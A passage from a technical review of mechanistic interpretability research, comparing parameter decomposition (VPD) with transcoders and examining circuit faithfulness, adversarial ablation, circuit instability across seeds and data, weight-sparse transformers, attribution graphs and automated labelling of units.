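It isn't obvious how to count the parts. The simplest method counts the active features in each transcoder and the active subcomponents in each matrix. But VPD uses two matrices for every MLP, and a CLT feature can write to several layers, so a second method counts all the active parts that help reconstruct one MLP's output. A third counts the numbers that make up the active parts. A per-layer transcoder feature has one read direction and one write direction in the 768-dimensional residual stream, so it has 1,536 numbers. An MLP subcomponent has 3,840, because one of its two directions is in the residual stream and the other is in the space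 of the 3,072 MLP neurons. A CLT feature in the first layer also has 3,840, because it has one read direction and a write direction for each of the four layers.

VPD had the lower loss on all three counts. However, the test measured predictions, and the researchers had trained VPD to match the model's predictions but the transcoders to match each MLP's output. When they retrained the transcoders to match predictions too, VPD's lead disappeared. With 16 active features per layer, the best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

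The retrained transcoders had a different problem. They did well only under the conditions they had trained in. The table shows the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders when every layer receives its input from the original network, and when errors pass from one layer to the next:

| Training condition | Tested on original inputs | Tested with errors passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
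| Errors passed on | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |

These transcoders had learned to cancel out one another's errors rather than to reproduce what their MLPs do, so they performed badly when those errors changed. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were more robust, raising the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when used singly and by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four ran together. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every test.

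Bushnaq and colleagues take this stability as a sign of faithfulness, and describe VPD's higher loss in some tests as the trade-off. This is plausible, since a masked matrix is still built from pieces of the original. But VPD was also trained with random subsets of matrices masked, conditions much like those in all of the tests, while each transcoder was trained in a single condition. Some of VPD's stability could therefore come from its more varied training, and a transcoder trained on a mixture of conditions might also have been more stable.

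Outside groups have had more trouble with VPD. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, tried it on one MLP matrix in each of GPT-2 small and three Qwen2.5 models. The original version didn't reproduce the models well enough to compare its circuits with those of other methods, so they had to replace the loss on the model's predictions with one on the matrix's own output. Cao and colleagues also got better results from VPD when they added a loss of that kind. Their explanation is that in a deep model, a signal from the final output is a poor guide because it has to travel back through many layers to reach the matrix. The trouble could also come from less careful tuning, since VPD needs a lot of tuning.

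### Bigger dictionaries and different seeds

SAEs and transcoders have a well-known fault called feature splitting. With a larger dictionary, they tend to replace one broad feature, such as "opening bracket", with several narrow ones, such as "opening bracket in code" and "opening bracket in a citation". The number of features then depends on the size of the dictionary, so we can learn little about the network from it.

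VPD shouldn't split its parts this way, because unneeded pieces have to be harmless in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by running VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them each time. (This count is lower than 9,972 because it includes only subcomponents active at least once per million tokens.) Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. The transcoders used nearly all their features, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

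A second test checked whether the extra features were fragments of old ones. Two features matched if their write directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of features had more than one match in the large one, while only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest.

That second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because VPD's subcomponents differ a lot from run to run, and a subcomponent with no match can't have two. The pattern held for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, which eases this worry somewhat, but the flat count is stronger evidence.

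The differences between runs are a concern in their own right, as they were for the transcoder features that Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated each method with five random seeds, looked up the closest match for every part in another run, and averaged the cosine similarities:

| Method | Average similarity of closest match |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on MLP outputs | 0.81 |
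| CLTs, trained on MLP outputs | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on predictions | 0.44 |
| CLTs, trained on predictions | 0.35 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |

The last row is lower because a whole subcomponent matches only if both of its directions do. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions, so if each of those is around 0.5, the product is about 0.25. Before training, the figures for VPD were 0.13 for single directions and 0.01 for whole subcomponents, so the runs converge to some extent during training.

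Separate runs of VPD agree with each other slightly more than runs of transcoders trained on predictions, but much less than runs of transcoders trained in the usual way. Having to match what happens at every layer seems to constrain a transcoder's features more than having to match the final output does. Features that agree across runs can still be unfaithful, because two runs can learn the same wrong mechanism from the same data.

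Bushnaq and colleagues say they are unsure how much this matters. They suspect that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions. If they are right, a VPD subcomponent is a legitimate piece of the network, but another run could have split the same weights differently. Any claim that the network has a subcomponent for some job would need checking across several runs.

### Attention shared between heads

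VPD's most distinctive results are about attention. VPD decomposes a layer's query matrix for all heads at once, and does the same with the key matrix, so a subcomponent can span several heads. Circuit tracing and path patching of whole heads don't explain attention patterns that several heads produce together.

A head decides how much to attend from token $t$ to an earlier token $t'$ by comparing a query vector with a key vector. Once the query and key matrices are sums of rank-one pieces, the attention score is a sum over pairs of pieces. Leaving out a constant scale, the score in head $h$ is

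$$Z^h_{t,t'} = \sum_{c,c'} (V_{Q,c}\cdot x_t)\;\Big(U_{Q,c}^{h\,\top} R_\tau\, U^h_{K,c'}\Big)\;(V_{K,c'}\cdot x_{t'}),$$

where $x_t$ is the input to the attention layer at token $t$. The first factor measures how strongly the current token activates query subcomponent $c$. The last does the same for key subcomponent $c'$ at the earlier token. The middle factor depends only on the weights and on the distance $\tau$ between the tokens, because the model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, and $R_\tau$ is the resulting rotation.

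Suppose the query subcomponent has an activation of 2 and the key subcomponent an activation of 3. If the middle factor is 0.5 for adjacent tokens and −0.1 for tokens ten apart, the pair adds 3.0 to the score in the first case and subtracts 0.6 in the second, so it favours recent tokens regardless of their content.

Bushnaq and colleagues found a real pair of this kind in the second layer, which has six heads, numbered 0 to 5. VPD used only 15 query and 48 key subcomponents there, which makes 720 pairs. The largest query subcomponent (number 316) is needed at 96.7% of tokens, and the largest key subcomponent (number 329) at 99.8%. In most of the heads, the middle factor for this pair is large at short distances and weak or negative at long ones. This fits attending to the previous token, a very common behaviour in language models. Head 1 does this most, with about 60% of its attention on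 the previous token, and a researcher working head by head would probably call it the previous-token head and look no further.

In the ablation test, the researchers removed one query subcomponent at a time and measured the average attention at each distance. Removing number 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that normally attend to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on the average. The researchers also subtracted only this pair's contribution from the attention scores on individual prompts, and the attention to recent tokens disappeared.

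The second experiment is more specific. Removing number 316 also removes its pairings with all the other key subcomponents, so that alone doesn't show that key 329 is the partner. Most of the other removals had no visible effect, but this isn't surprising, since most of the other subcomponents are needed at only a fraction of tokens and averaging over all tokens would hide their effects. Still, together the two tests are good evidence that this pair produces the attention to recent tokens.

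It is less clear whether this is one computation. Suppose each head had its own previous-token mechanism, and all of them read the same direction. Their query pieces would add up to a single rank-one matrix. VPD's frequency loss discourages such merged mechanisms, but it wouldn't favour splitting this one if the pieces are all needed at the same tokens. In the discussion under *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a forum post announcing the work, one of the researchers concedes that the method would have trouble telling apart several circuits that are all in use at every token. VPD could therefore fail to distinguish six similar mechanisms from one shared mechanism.

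Different heads copy different information from the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the residual stream that each head reads from and writes to, giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary more. The parts that different heads read from overlapped about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less. The heads may attend to the same token to copy more information than one head could carry, but the researchers call the evidence for this weak.

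Other pairs are more selective. Query subcomponent 316 also pairs with key subcomponent 119, which is needed at 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Some heads use this pair to look back a few tokens, and head 4 uses it to look back much further. The pair could help the model track when the text is inside a list or a quotation.

A third case is a query subcomponent that responds strongly to nearly every verb like "is" or "seems". It mainly matters when "it", "there" or "here" came before the verb, as in "there is a problem". This is because a query subcomponent affects the attention score only if some earlier token activates a matching key subcomponent, and the two that match this one respond to those words. The mechanism is crude and sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

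All of these findings come from interpreting what VPD produced. Cao and colleagues instead checked their own method against the known indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. They scored pairs of weight components by how often both were in use and how well the direction one writes matches the direction the other reads. The method found a duplicate-name component in one head and an induction component in another, both feeding a component in one of the S-inhibition heads, as in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. Cao and colleagues knew which circuit they were looking for, so this is a weaker test than finding an unknown one, but it shows that weight components can match a circuit that other researchers found by a different method.

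### Turning every emoticon into a surprised face

If subcomponents are real working parts, changing one should change the model's behaviour predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". They couldn't just make it write "o" after every colon, because most colons aren't part of an emoticon.

VPD had found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. The researchers picked one, kept its read direction $V$, and replaced its write direction $U$ with the direction that raises the logit of "o":

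$$W' = W - \left(U + \alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}\right)V^{\top}.$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is included because this subcomponent's activation is negative on emoticons. With $\alpha=3$ and an activation of −4, the edited subcomponent writes −3 × −4 = 12 units in the direction of "o". On a colon that introduces a list, the activation is close to zero, so the edit has little effect.

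The edit worked, and it took no training. The researchers compared it with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a low-rank addition to a matrix. They trained LoRAs on the same MLP matrix to predict "o" after an emoticon's first character while changing other predictions as little as possible. They measured side effects as the KL divergence from the original model, on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon and on text in general.

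With ten training examples, LoRA had a better trade-off than the hand edit between success and side effects near emoticons, but a worse one on general text. With 947 examples, LoRA was better on both. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* also says the edit's side effects are similarly low but "there's still a performance gap".

The researchers also used this subcomponent to choose both the LoRA training examples and the tokens on which they measured success, selecting places where it was active or needed. Any emoticons it missed would therefore not have counted against the hand edit, and the other five emoticon subcomponents suggest that there may be some. The selection also helped LoRA, because in an ordinary comparison VPD would not be used to find its training examples.

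Bushnaq and colleagues call the example "cherry picked". They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents that dealt only with them, and they used the first editing technique they tried. Most behaviours are unlikely to be this easy to isolate. They think hand edits might be most useful where labelled examples are hard to get, or where someone needs to understand exactly what an edit changes.

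## Do small circuits leave out computation that matters?

Emoticons were an easy case because a handful of subcomponents process them and little else. To see how subcomponents interact on more ordinary predictions, Bushnaq and colleagues built graphs for single prompts. They found that a circuit of six subcomponents could assign the right answer a higher probability than the whole model did, yet leave out much of the model's computation.

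### Six subcomponents or 150

The prompt is "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Many of the subcomponents with some causal importance on this prompt only help to predict other words. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore kept the subcomponents fixed and fitted new importance values for this one prediction, minimising

$$-0.5\log p_{\mathrm{random}}(\text{her}) - 0.5\log p_{\mathrm{adv}}(\text{her}) + 0.09\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{imp}}.$$

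These are VPD's random, adversarial and importance losses, with the probability of "her" in place of the model's full set of predictions. The 150 subcomponents that still had an importance above zero at the end are the nodes of the graph.

The arrow from subcomponent $c'$ to subcomponent $c$ has the weight

$$\mathrm{attr}(c'\to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\,g_{c'},$$

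where $a$ is a subcomponent's activation and $g$ its importance. The asterisk means that the gradient doesn't pass through any other subcomponent, so the arrow covers only direct effects.

The two strongest arrows into "her" belong to separate pathways. One starts at "princess", passes through the first MLP, and uses the last attention layer to carry to "lost" the information that the subject is female. Removing the last subcomponent of this pathway from the original model changes its top prediction to "his". The other pathway starts at "lost" and uses the third layer's MLP, apparently to predict a pronoun after a verb.

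The researchers then pruned the graph again without random or adversarial masks. They required only that the model still predict "her" when the importance values themselves served as masks, which switches off everything outside the graph. Just six subcomponents survived, and they match the strongest parts of the two pathways almost exactly. This looks like a very good result, because the small graph is readable and contains the core of the large one. But it fails completely under adversarial ablation:

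| Graph | Everything else off | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "her", 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "her", 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "his", 160 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The last row is for "The prince lost his crown", where the full model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The problem with the six subcomponents doesn't show up under random masks. A graph pruned with random masks had 14 subcomponents, and its probability for "his" also fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks.

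The six subcomponents also predict "her" on another sentence, "The lady lost her crown", with a probability of 0.895 when everything else is off but only 0.275 with random masks. The prince prompt has its own six-subcomponent graph, and running the princess prompt with those six gives "his". Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to a male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

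The two sizes aren't quite comparable, however. In the run that left six subcomponents, the importance penalty had a coefficient of 1.0 instead of 0.09, so the stronger penalty probably explains some of the difference between 6 and 150. The larger graph had also trained against the kind of attack used to test it, a search of only four steps, so its result of 0.443 doesn't show that it would survive a stronger attack.

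### Why beating the model is a warning sign

Removing the parts outside the circuit raises the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.895, so those parts affect the prediction.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model is choosing between "her" and "his", and the circuit raises the logit difference in favour of "her" by 2. Outside the circuit, one part lowers the difference by 3 and another raises it by 2:

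| Parts left on | Logit difference | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2 − 3 + 2 = 1 | 0.73 |
| Circuit alone | 2 | 0.88 |
| Circuit and the opposing part | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0.27 |

The circuit alone does better than the full model because it leaves out computation that promotes "his", along with most of the computation that counteracts it. An adversary keeps the computation that promotes "his" and removes what counteracts it. Bushnaq and colleagues explain the princess result by saying that the six subcomponents are enough to promote "her" but don't suppress the pathways that would predict something else.

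The pruning objective encourages this, because it rewards any increase in the probability of "her", even beyond 0.586. An objective that rewarded matching the model's full set of probabilities would penalise the overshoot. The 150-subcomponent graph also overshoots, reaching 1.000 when everything else is off, so it must also leave out some computation.

### Closing a bracket

On the prompt `< u , v >`, the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after "v". Pruning left 158 subcomponents with adversarial masks and 14 with neither random nor adversarial masks. For this prompt, Bushnaq and colleagues also removed some of the subcomponents from the original model, a check that doesn't depend on an adversary.

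Removing the second attention layer's output subcomponents at "v" from the original model lowered the probability of the closing bracket to 0.015. In the 158-subcomponent graph under adversarial masks, the same removal lowered it to 0.021. But when everything outside that graph was off, the probability stayed near 1.000 after the removal. Someone relying on this last test would conclude that the second attention layer was unnecessary. Indeed, the main pathways in the 14-subcomponent graph carry information from the opening bracket to the third attention layer without using the second.

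This is the paper's best evidence for adversarial pruning, though the removal may have disrupted the model more generally. The model's top prediction became the end of the document, with a probability of only 0.056. Removing the third attention layer's output had a more specific effect. The probability of `>` fell to 0.02 and that of a round closing bracket rose from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicted a closing bracket but no longer identified the right kind.

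A part can also be necessary without being an interesting step in the computation. In the last attention layer, removing one output subcomponent ruined the prediction, while removing all the others only lowered it to 0.498. Bushnaq and colleagues think this subcomponent mainly sets the typical size of the activations. Some of the 158 subcomponents may therefore serve a general purpose like this, which an explanation of bracket closing could mention only briefly.

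### From a few prompts to the published literature

Bushnaq and colleagues believe that the same problem affects a large share of published work on finding circuits. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If a circuit contains everything that matters, any mixture of the remaining parts can stay on or be removed without changing the answer.
2. Most methods test only one mixture, in which everything outside the circuit is removed at once.
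3. A large model has so many parts that a search can find a set whose removal happens to give the right answer, even though the model uses those parts.
4. This happened in VPD's own graphs, although the search could only choose among fixed subcomponents.
5. Circuits found without an adversary are therefore likely to leave out parts that the model uses.

Results on the indirect-object circuit give the argument some support. The circuit passed Wang and colleagues' test when they chose sets of heads at random, but failed when they searched for the most damaging sets.

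But a few prompts on one small model are weak evidence about a whole literature, and Bushnaq and colleagues didn't run their adversary on any published circuit. The argument is strongest for methods that learn a mask by directly optimising the circuit's score. ACDC and attribution patching choose parts by their individual effects, so they are less likely to find a combination that scores well by chance. ACDC also compares the circuit's predictions with the full model's, so it doesn't reward a circuit for being more confident than the model.

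One researcher on parameter decomposition suspects that recent neuron circuits have the same flaw, but hasn't tested this. Arora and colleagues chose their neurons with gradient estimates and also tested what remained without them, so their circuits have passed a somewhat harder test than the six subcomponents did. Nobody has reported how these circuits perform under adversarial ablation.

### How strong should the adversary be?

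The premise that any mixture must be harmless is too strong, because an adversary can make individually harmless noise from unused circuits add up. When testing the whole decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues limit this by sharing the masks across a batch of texts. They can't do that with a single prompt, so the adversary controls only the subcomponents that had some importance on the prompt to begin with, and the others get random masks. Noise from the thousands of inactive subcomponents is therefore unlikely to explain why the six failed, but the failure could still involve parts that the model needed only for another word in the sentence.

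VPD's own decomposition also fails when the search for bad masks runs for longer:

| Steps of search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of roughly 8, if the model's own probabilities are well calibrated. At 160 steps, the masked model's divergence is far higher, so it must be confidently predicting the wrong tokens. The test used a batch of 128 texts with 512 tokens each, so noise peculiar to one text is unlikely to explain the result, and the decomposition probably has some systematic faults.

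Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is less robust than they would like. They are unsure how much robustness to demand, because explanations of separate prompts won't combine into an explanation of the model if the requirement is too weak, and decompositions that most people would consider correct will fail the test if it is too strict.

One proposal is to base the standard on the ablations that people want to make. If someone removes the subcomponents for biology to make a model forget it, the edited model should still behave normally on other subjects. An edit that happens to line up with noise on a few unrelated texts does little harm, but a systematic fault could damage the model on many.

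This is sensible for editing but less satisfactory as a definition of faithfulness, because whether an explanation is true shouldn't depend on what someone plans to do with it. It also doesn't specify how many steps of search to use. The princess graphs were tested with 4 steps and the full decomposition with up to 320, and there is no agreed point at which a failure stops counting against the explanation.

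### Scores that depend on how the rest is removed

Even without an adversary, circuit scores depend heavily on the details of the ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* re-tested the indirect-object circuit, which had originally kept 87% of the logit difference. The original test replaced whole heads with their average outputs and distinguished between token positions.

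Removing connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. Removing position-specific connections best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit, but its median score was well over 100%. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages gave lower scores, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one.

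The score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Summing first gives 5 / 5 = 100%, while averaging the per-prompt percentages gives (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

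Some of these choices change what the circuit has to compute. Setting activations to zero removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the components that work that out. Replacing activations with averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. The choice of ablation also helps explain why ACDC missed units that used only token positions in Conmy and colleagues' small transformers. The connections to those units matter under zero ablation but not when the replacement activations come from another prompt. When the same ablation was used to define the correct circuit and to search for it, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

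The 87% score comes from one particular test, so it doesn't mean that 13% of the computation is missing. A different but equally reasonable test could have led Wang and colleagues to include different parts in the circuit.

A circuit's score also depends on the wording of the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP to find circuits in GPT-2 for several versions of the indirect-object task, keeping 5% of the edges. The circuits often had negative faithfulness even on the version used to find them. The circuit found on sentences with the names in one order scored −0.12 on those sentences but 0.20 on sentences with the names in the other order. The circuits found on passive sentences and on sentences with three people scored −0.52 and −0.85 on their own versions.

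These results seem to conflict with Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, where EAP had an average distance of only 0.03 from perfect faithfulness on the same task and model. One reason may be that the benchmark averages over circuits of every size, so circuits with up to 5% of the edges account for a twentieth of the score. A method can score well even if its small circuits, the only ones anyone could read, are poor.

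### Circuits that change with the data

Finding a circuit usually means averaging each edge's effect over a sample of prompts and keeping the edges with the largest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that a circuit found this way is a statistical estimate and should come with a measure of uncertainty.

Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.12 and 0.08, and each effect varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 prompts, each measured average has a standard error of 0.05. If the two edges vary independently, the weaker one will have the larger measured average in more than a quarter of samples. If the cut-off then falls between the two measured averages, the circuit will include the weaker edge and leave out the stronger one.

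Méloux and colleagues measured the exact patching effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task and found that the effects varied a lot between prompts of the same kind. Estimating the effects with gradients added further error. They then tested two gradient-based methods, EAP and EAP-IG, on three standard tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They drew 100 new samples from the original prompts, paraphrased the prompts, and changed settings such as the kind of ablation and whether to use the mean or the median. Nearly all of these changes produced very different circuits. When they varied several settings at once on the greater-than task, no method gave consistently similar results.

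This instability makes a single run weak evidence that a particular edge matters. It doesn't prove that any one of these circuits is wrong, because when two edges are nearly interchangeable, one may replace the other without changing the explanation much, and a model may really handle differently worded prompts in different ways. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely resampling the prompts and reporting how much the circuit changes.

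Circuits for different tasks can also be too similar. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts they share divided by the number of parts that appear in either. For circuits of whole heads and MLPs found with EAP-IG in Gemma 2 models, the overlap was between 0.62 and 1.00. The circuits for Boolean logic and for indirect objects were identical, so they can't explain what is special about either task. Neuron circuits distinguish tasks better, which is a point in their favour. Their overlaps were at most 0.19, except between the circuits for two closely related sets of science questions.

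### Two circuits for the same job

More data won't show which circuit is right if several fit equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found different circuits that reproduced the same model's behaviour with no errors, and the same circuit could have more than one valid interpretation. Those models were simple, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in GPT-2.

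One study learned a mask over GPT-2's connections for the indirect-object task, setting every excluded connection to zero. It then learned a second mask with an extra penalty for using connections from the first. Both circuits always preferred the right name. The first had 1,158 connections and the second 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Repeating the procedure gave 20 good circuits with less and less in common, and one circuit needed only three connections.

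Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has many working mechanisms for the task in normal use, and that no single circuit is *the* mechanism. But when they removed the first circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about what guessing between two names would give. The rest of the model still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. In the second case, masking created a new mechanism from GPT-2's parts instead of finding one that GPT-2 uses.

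Choosing what a mask removes is itself a way of programming a network. Earlier work found that masks could make vision networks perform well even when their weights were random, so the choice of connections can take the place of training. A search through tens of thousands of connections in GPT-2 could plausibly find three that give the right answer, even though those three probably don't capture how the model normally does a task for which Wang and colleagues found 26 heads.

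### Weight-sparse transformers

In 2025, Gao and colleagues tried to make circuits readable by changing how the model is trained. They trained weight-sparse transformers, in which only a small fraction of the weights are nonzero, so each unit connects to few others. They then learned which units to keep for a narrow task and fixed the rest at their average activations. The resulting circuits were smaller than those of ordinary models and easy to read. This method explains the sparse model directly, which avoids the errors a replacement model could introduce, but pruning can still misdescribe the model's computation.

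A replication in 2026 used small models trained on simple stories. It mostly confirmed that weight-sparse models have smaller circuits, and these again looked interpretable. One task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. Another used sentences about two people, in which the pronoun had to match the first name. The replication then gave four reasons to doubt the circuits:

- **A nonsense task.** The researcher changed the first task so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 units that did this with over 95% accuracy, though the model had never learned to do it. The real task needed about 10, so the nonsense circuit was larger, but still very small.
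- **Missing attention.** In the original model, one head attends strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, it attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the units it kept are active almost only on names, so nothing else gets copied. It therefore leaves out how the model finds the name.
- **Changed roles.** One unit had negative activations on female names in the circuit but positive activations on male names in the original model. Another detected questions in the circuit but not in the original.
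- **Wrong generalisation.** The pruning used only sentences whose two people had opposite genders. A circuit can solve these by matching the first name, or by choosing the opposite of the second. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both people had the same gender, so it must have been matching the first name. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs gave the right pronoun a probability close to 0 on those sentences.

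The last result is the most damaging because it shows that circuits can lead to false predictions about the model. The runs differed only in random starting point and data order, so a researcher who pruned only once could have reported either mechanism.

Part of the problem is normalisation, which rescales the final vector to a standard length. Suppose the original vector has length 10, with a component of 2 in the direction of the right answer. After pruning, it has length 4, with a component of 1 in that direction. The circuit contributes half as much towards the answer, but the ratio of that component to the vector's length has risen from 0.20 to 0.25, so the answer gets a higher logit. Freezing the normalisation at its original values prevents this, and doing so produced much larger circuits. This change improved generalisation in the larger of two models but worsened it in the smaller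 one.

The replication replaced each removed unit with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used its average value. Using averages might have produced more faithful circuits, though they would have had around 100 units even for matching a pronoun to a name. The results count against this way of pruning, not against training sparse models. The researcher expects attribution graphs to be more faithful because their pruning doesn't directly optimise the answer, but this hasn't been tested.

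### Why an attribution graph can't compute the output

An attribution graph would be an incomplete explanation even if it kept every part that matters, because it records only how strongly each part influenced the next on one prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish it from a computational graph, which specifies how to calculate each value from the ones before it and so could be run on a new input to get an answer.

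Consider two units that compute different functions:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad y=ab.$$

At $a=b=1$, both units return 1 and have a slope of 1 with respect to each input. Activation times gradient therefore gives each arrow a weight of 1, and the two attribution graphs are identical. But if both inputs rise to 2, the first unit returns 3 and the second returns 4. Someone who had only the graph couldn't predict this change. They couldn't even recover the original output, since the arrow weights add up to 2 and the output was 1.

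Likewise, the princess graph shows that information about "princess" reaches the prediction and roughly how much it contributes, but you still need the model to calculate 0.586.

Filling the gap should be easy for some connections because, apart from normalisation, the inputs to queries, keys, values and the first half of each MLP are sums of earlier contributions. Neurons and attention patterns are harder because many subcomponents can affect one another's influence there. As a first check, Bushnaq and colleagues estimated how often two subcomponents feed strongly into the same neurons at the same token. Most pairs in the first layer barely interact, which would make the missing functions simpler to describe. The second layer has many more strong interactions, and they suspect that VPD may not have decomposed it properly.

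## Are the direct explanations harder to read?

An explanation can be hard to read because its individual units make no sense or because it has too many of them to follow. The best direct method's units are about as readable as transcoder features, even though researchers designed transcoder features for this purpose. Whole graphs from direct methods are much harder to follow than transcoder graphs, partly because they leave less out.

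### Spotting the text that doesn't belong

Bushnaq and colleagues used an intruder test to measure how coherent single units are. A language model is given several texts on which a unit is active, plus one "intruder" on which it isn't, and must identify the intruder. If the unit is active on the names of months, a text about cooking is easy to pick out. If it is active on an apparently random mixture, the language model can do no better than chance, which would be 20% with four genuine texts and one intruder.

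A VPD subcomponent counted as "active" when its causal importance exceeded a threshold. Scores were fairly poor with a threshold of zero but much better with 0.1. At 0.1, subcomponents scored about as well as the features of per-layer and cross-layer transcoders trained in the usual way, to match MLP outputs, and better than the features of transcoders trained end to end, to match the model's predictions.

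The threshold is reasonable because dropping subcomponents with importance below 0.1 barely affects the masked model's predictions. But it means the good score applies only to the clearer part of each subcomponent's activity. Neurons are also harder to interpret at weaker activations.

The result for end-to-end transcoders matters because only they matched or beat VPD's prediction loss when all four MLPs were replaced at once. So in this model, neither kind of transcoder beat VPD on both coherence and loss.

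A good score shows only that the texts have something in common, which may have little to do with what the unit contributes to the output. The test also needs intruder texts, on which the unit is inactive, and there are very few of these for the few subcomponents that are needed at nearly every token. A reader commenting on the announcement by Bushnaq and colleagues raised a related worry about parameter decomposition itself. If the method relies on parts that matter at few tokens, it may work poorly on the most important circuits, such as those for deception, which could be in use much of the time.

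### How a unit gets its label

Nobody can read the texts for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so language models usually write the labels. In a method OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, an explainer model receives texts marked with a neuron's activations and proposes a description. A simulator model then predicts the activations using only the description and the unmarked texts. The closer its predictions are to the real activations, the higher the description scores.

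Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 1 and 9. A simulator given a good description might predict 0, 0, 0 and 10, which has a correlation of 0.99 with the true values. Given a misleading description, it might predict 0, 0, 10 and 0, which has a correlation of −0.23. For the neurons in the Dallas circuit, Arora and colleagues used existing descriptions, each of which a simulator had ranked best of 20 candidates.

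Even the best label for a unit can be incomplete, especially if the unit has several roles. The pathway that carries "female" from "princess" to the prediction "her" includes subcomponent 3473 in the first layer's MLP. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this subcomponent is active on women's names, on text about women, and in various other contexts, many of them scientific. The label "female" is therefore fair on the princess prompt but poor in general. Even the smallest graph for that prompt, which has only six parts, includes this hard-to-summarise subcomponent.

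The other pathway ends in a subcomponent that is often needed when the model is about to predict an object pronoun. That is apparently its role here, but the automatic label doesn't mention it. The labels also missed that two query subcomponents tend to be active just after the first token of a text, a pattern that is easy to overlook when looking for a shared meaning because it concerns position. In the bracket-closing graph, the researchers couldn't work out what one attention subcomponent was for, even by reading the examples themselves. It seemed to be active between some pair of delimiters, but they couldn't tell which.

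### Can a single weight have a description?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied the smallest possible unit, a single entry of a weight matrix. They asked when a weight matters across all the text a model might see, rather than what it does in one circuit.

A method published in July 2026 sets one weight to zero and measures how much the model's predictions change at each token. A language model then receives the tokens that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on each side, and writes a short Python function that should return "true" wherever the weight matters. For one weight in a model trained on code, the function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

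The test restores the weight only where the function returns "true". Let $L_0$ be the original model's loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and $L_f$ the loss with it restored only where the function $f$ is true. Then

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}.$$

Restoring the weight only where $f$ is *false* gives a second number, called the inverse, which should be close to 0. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

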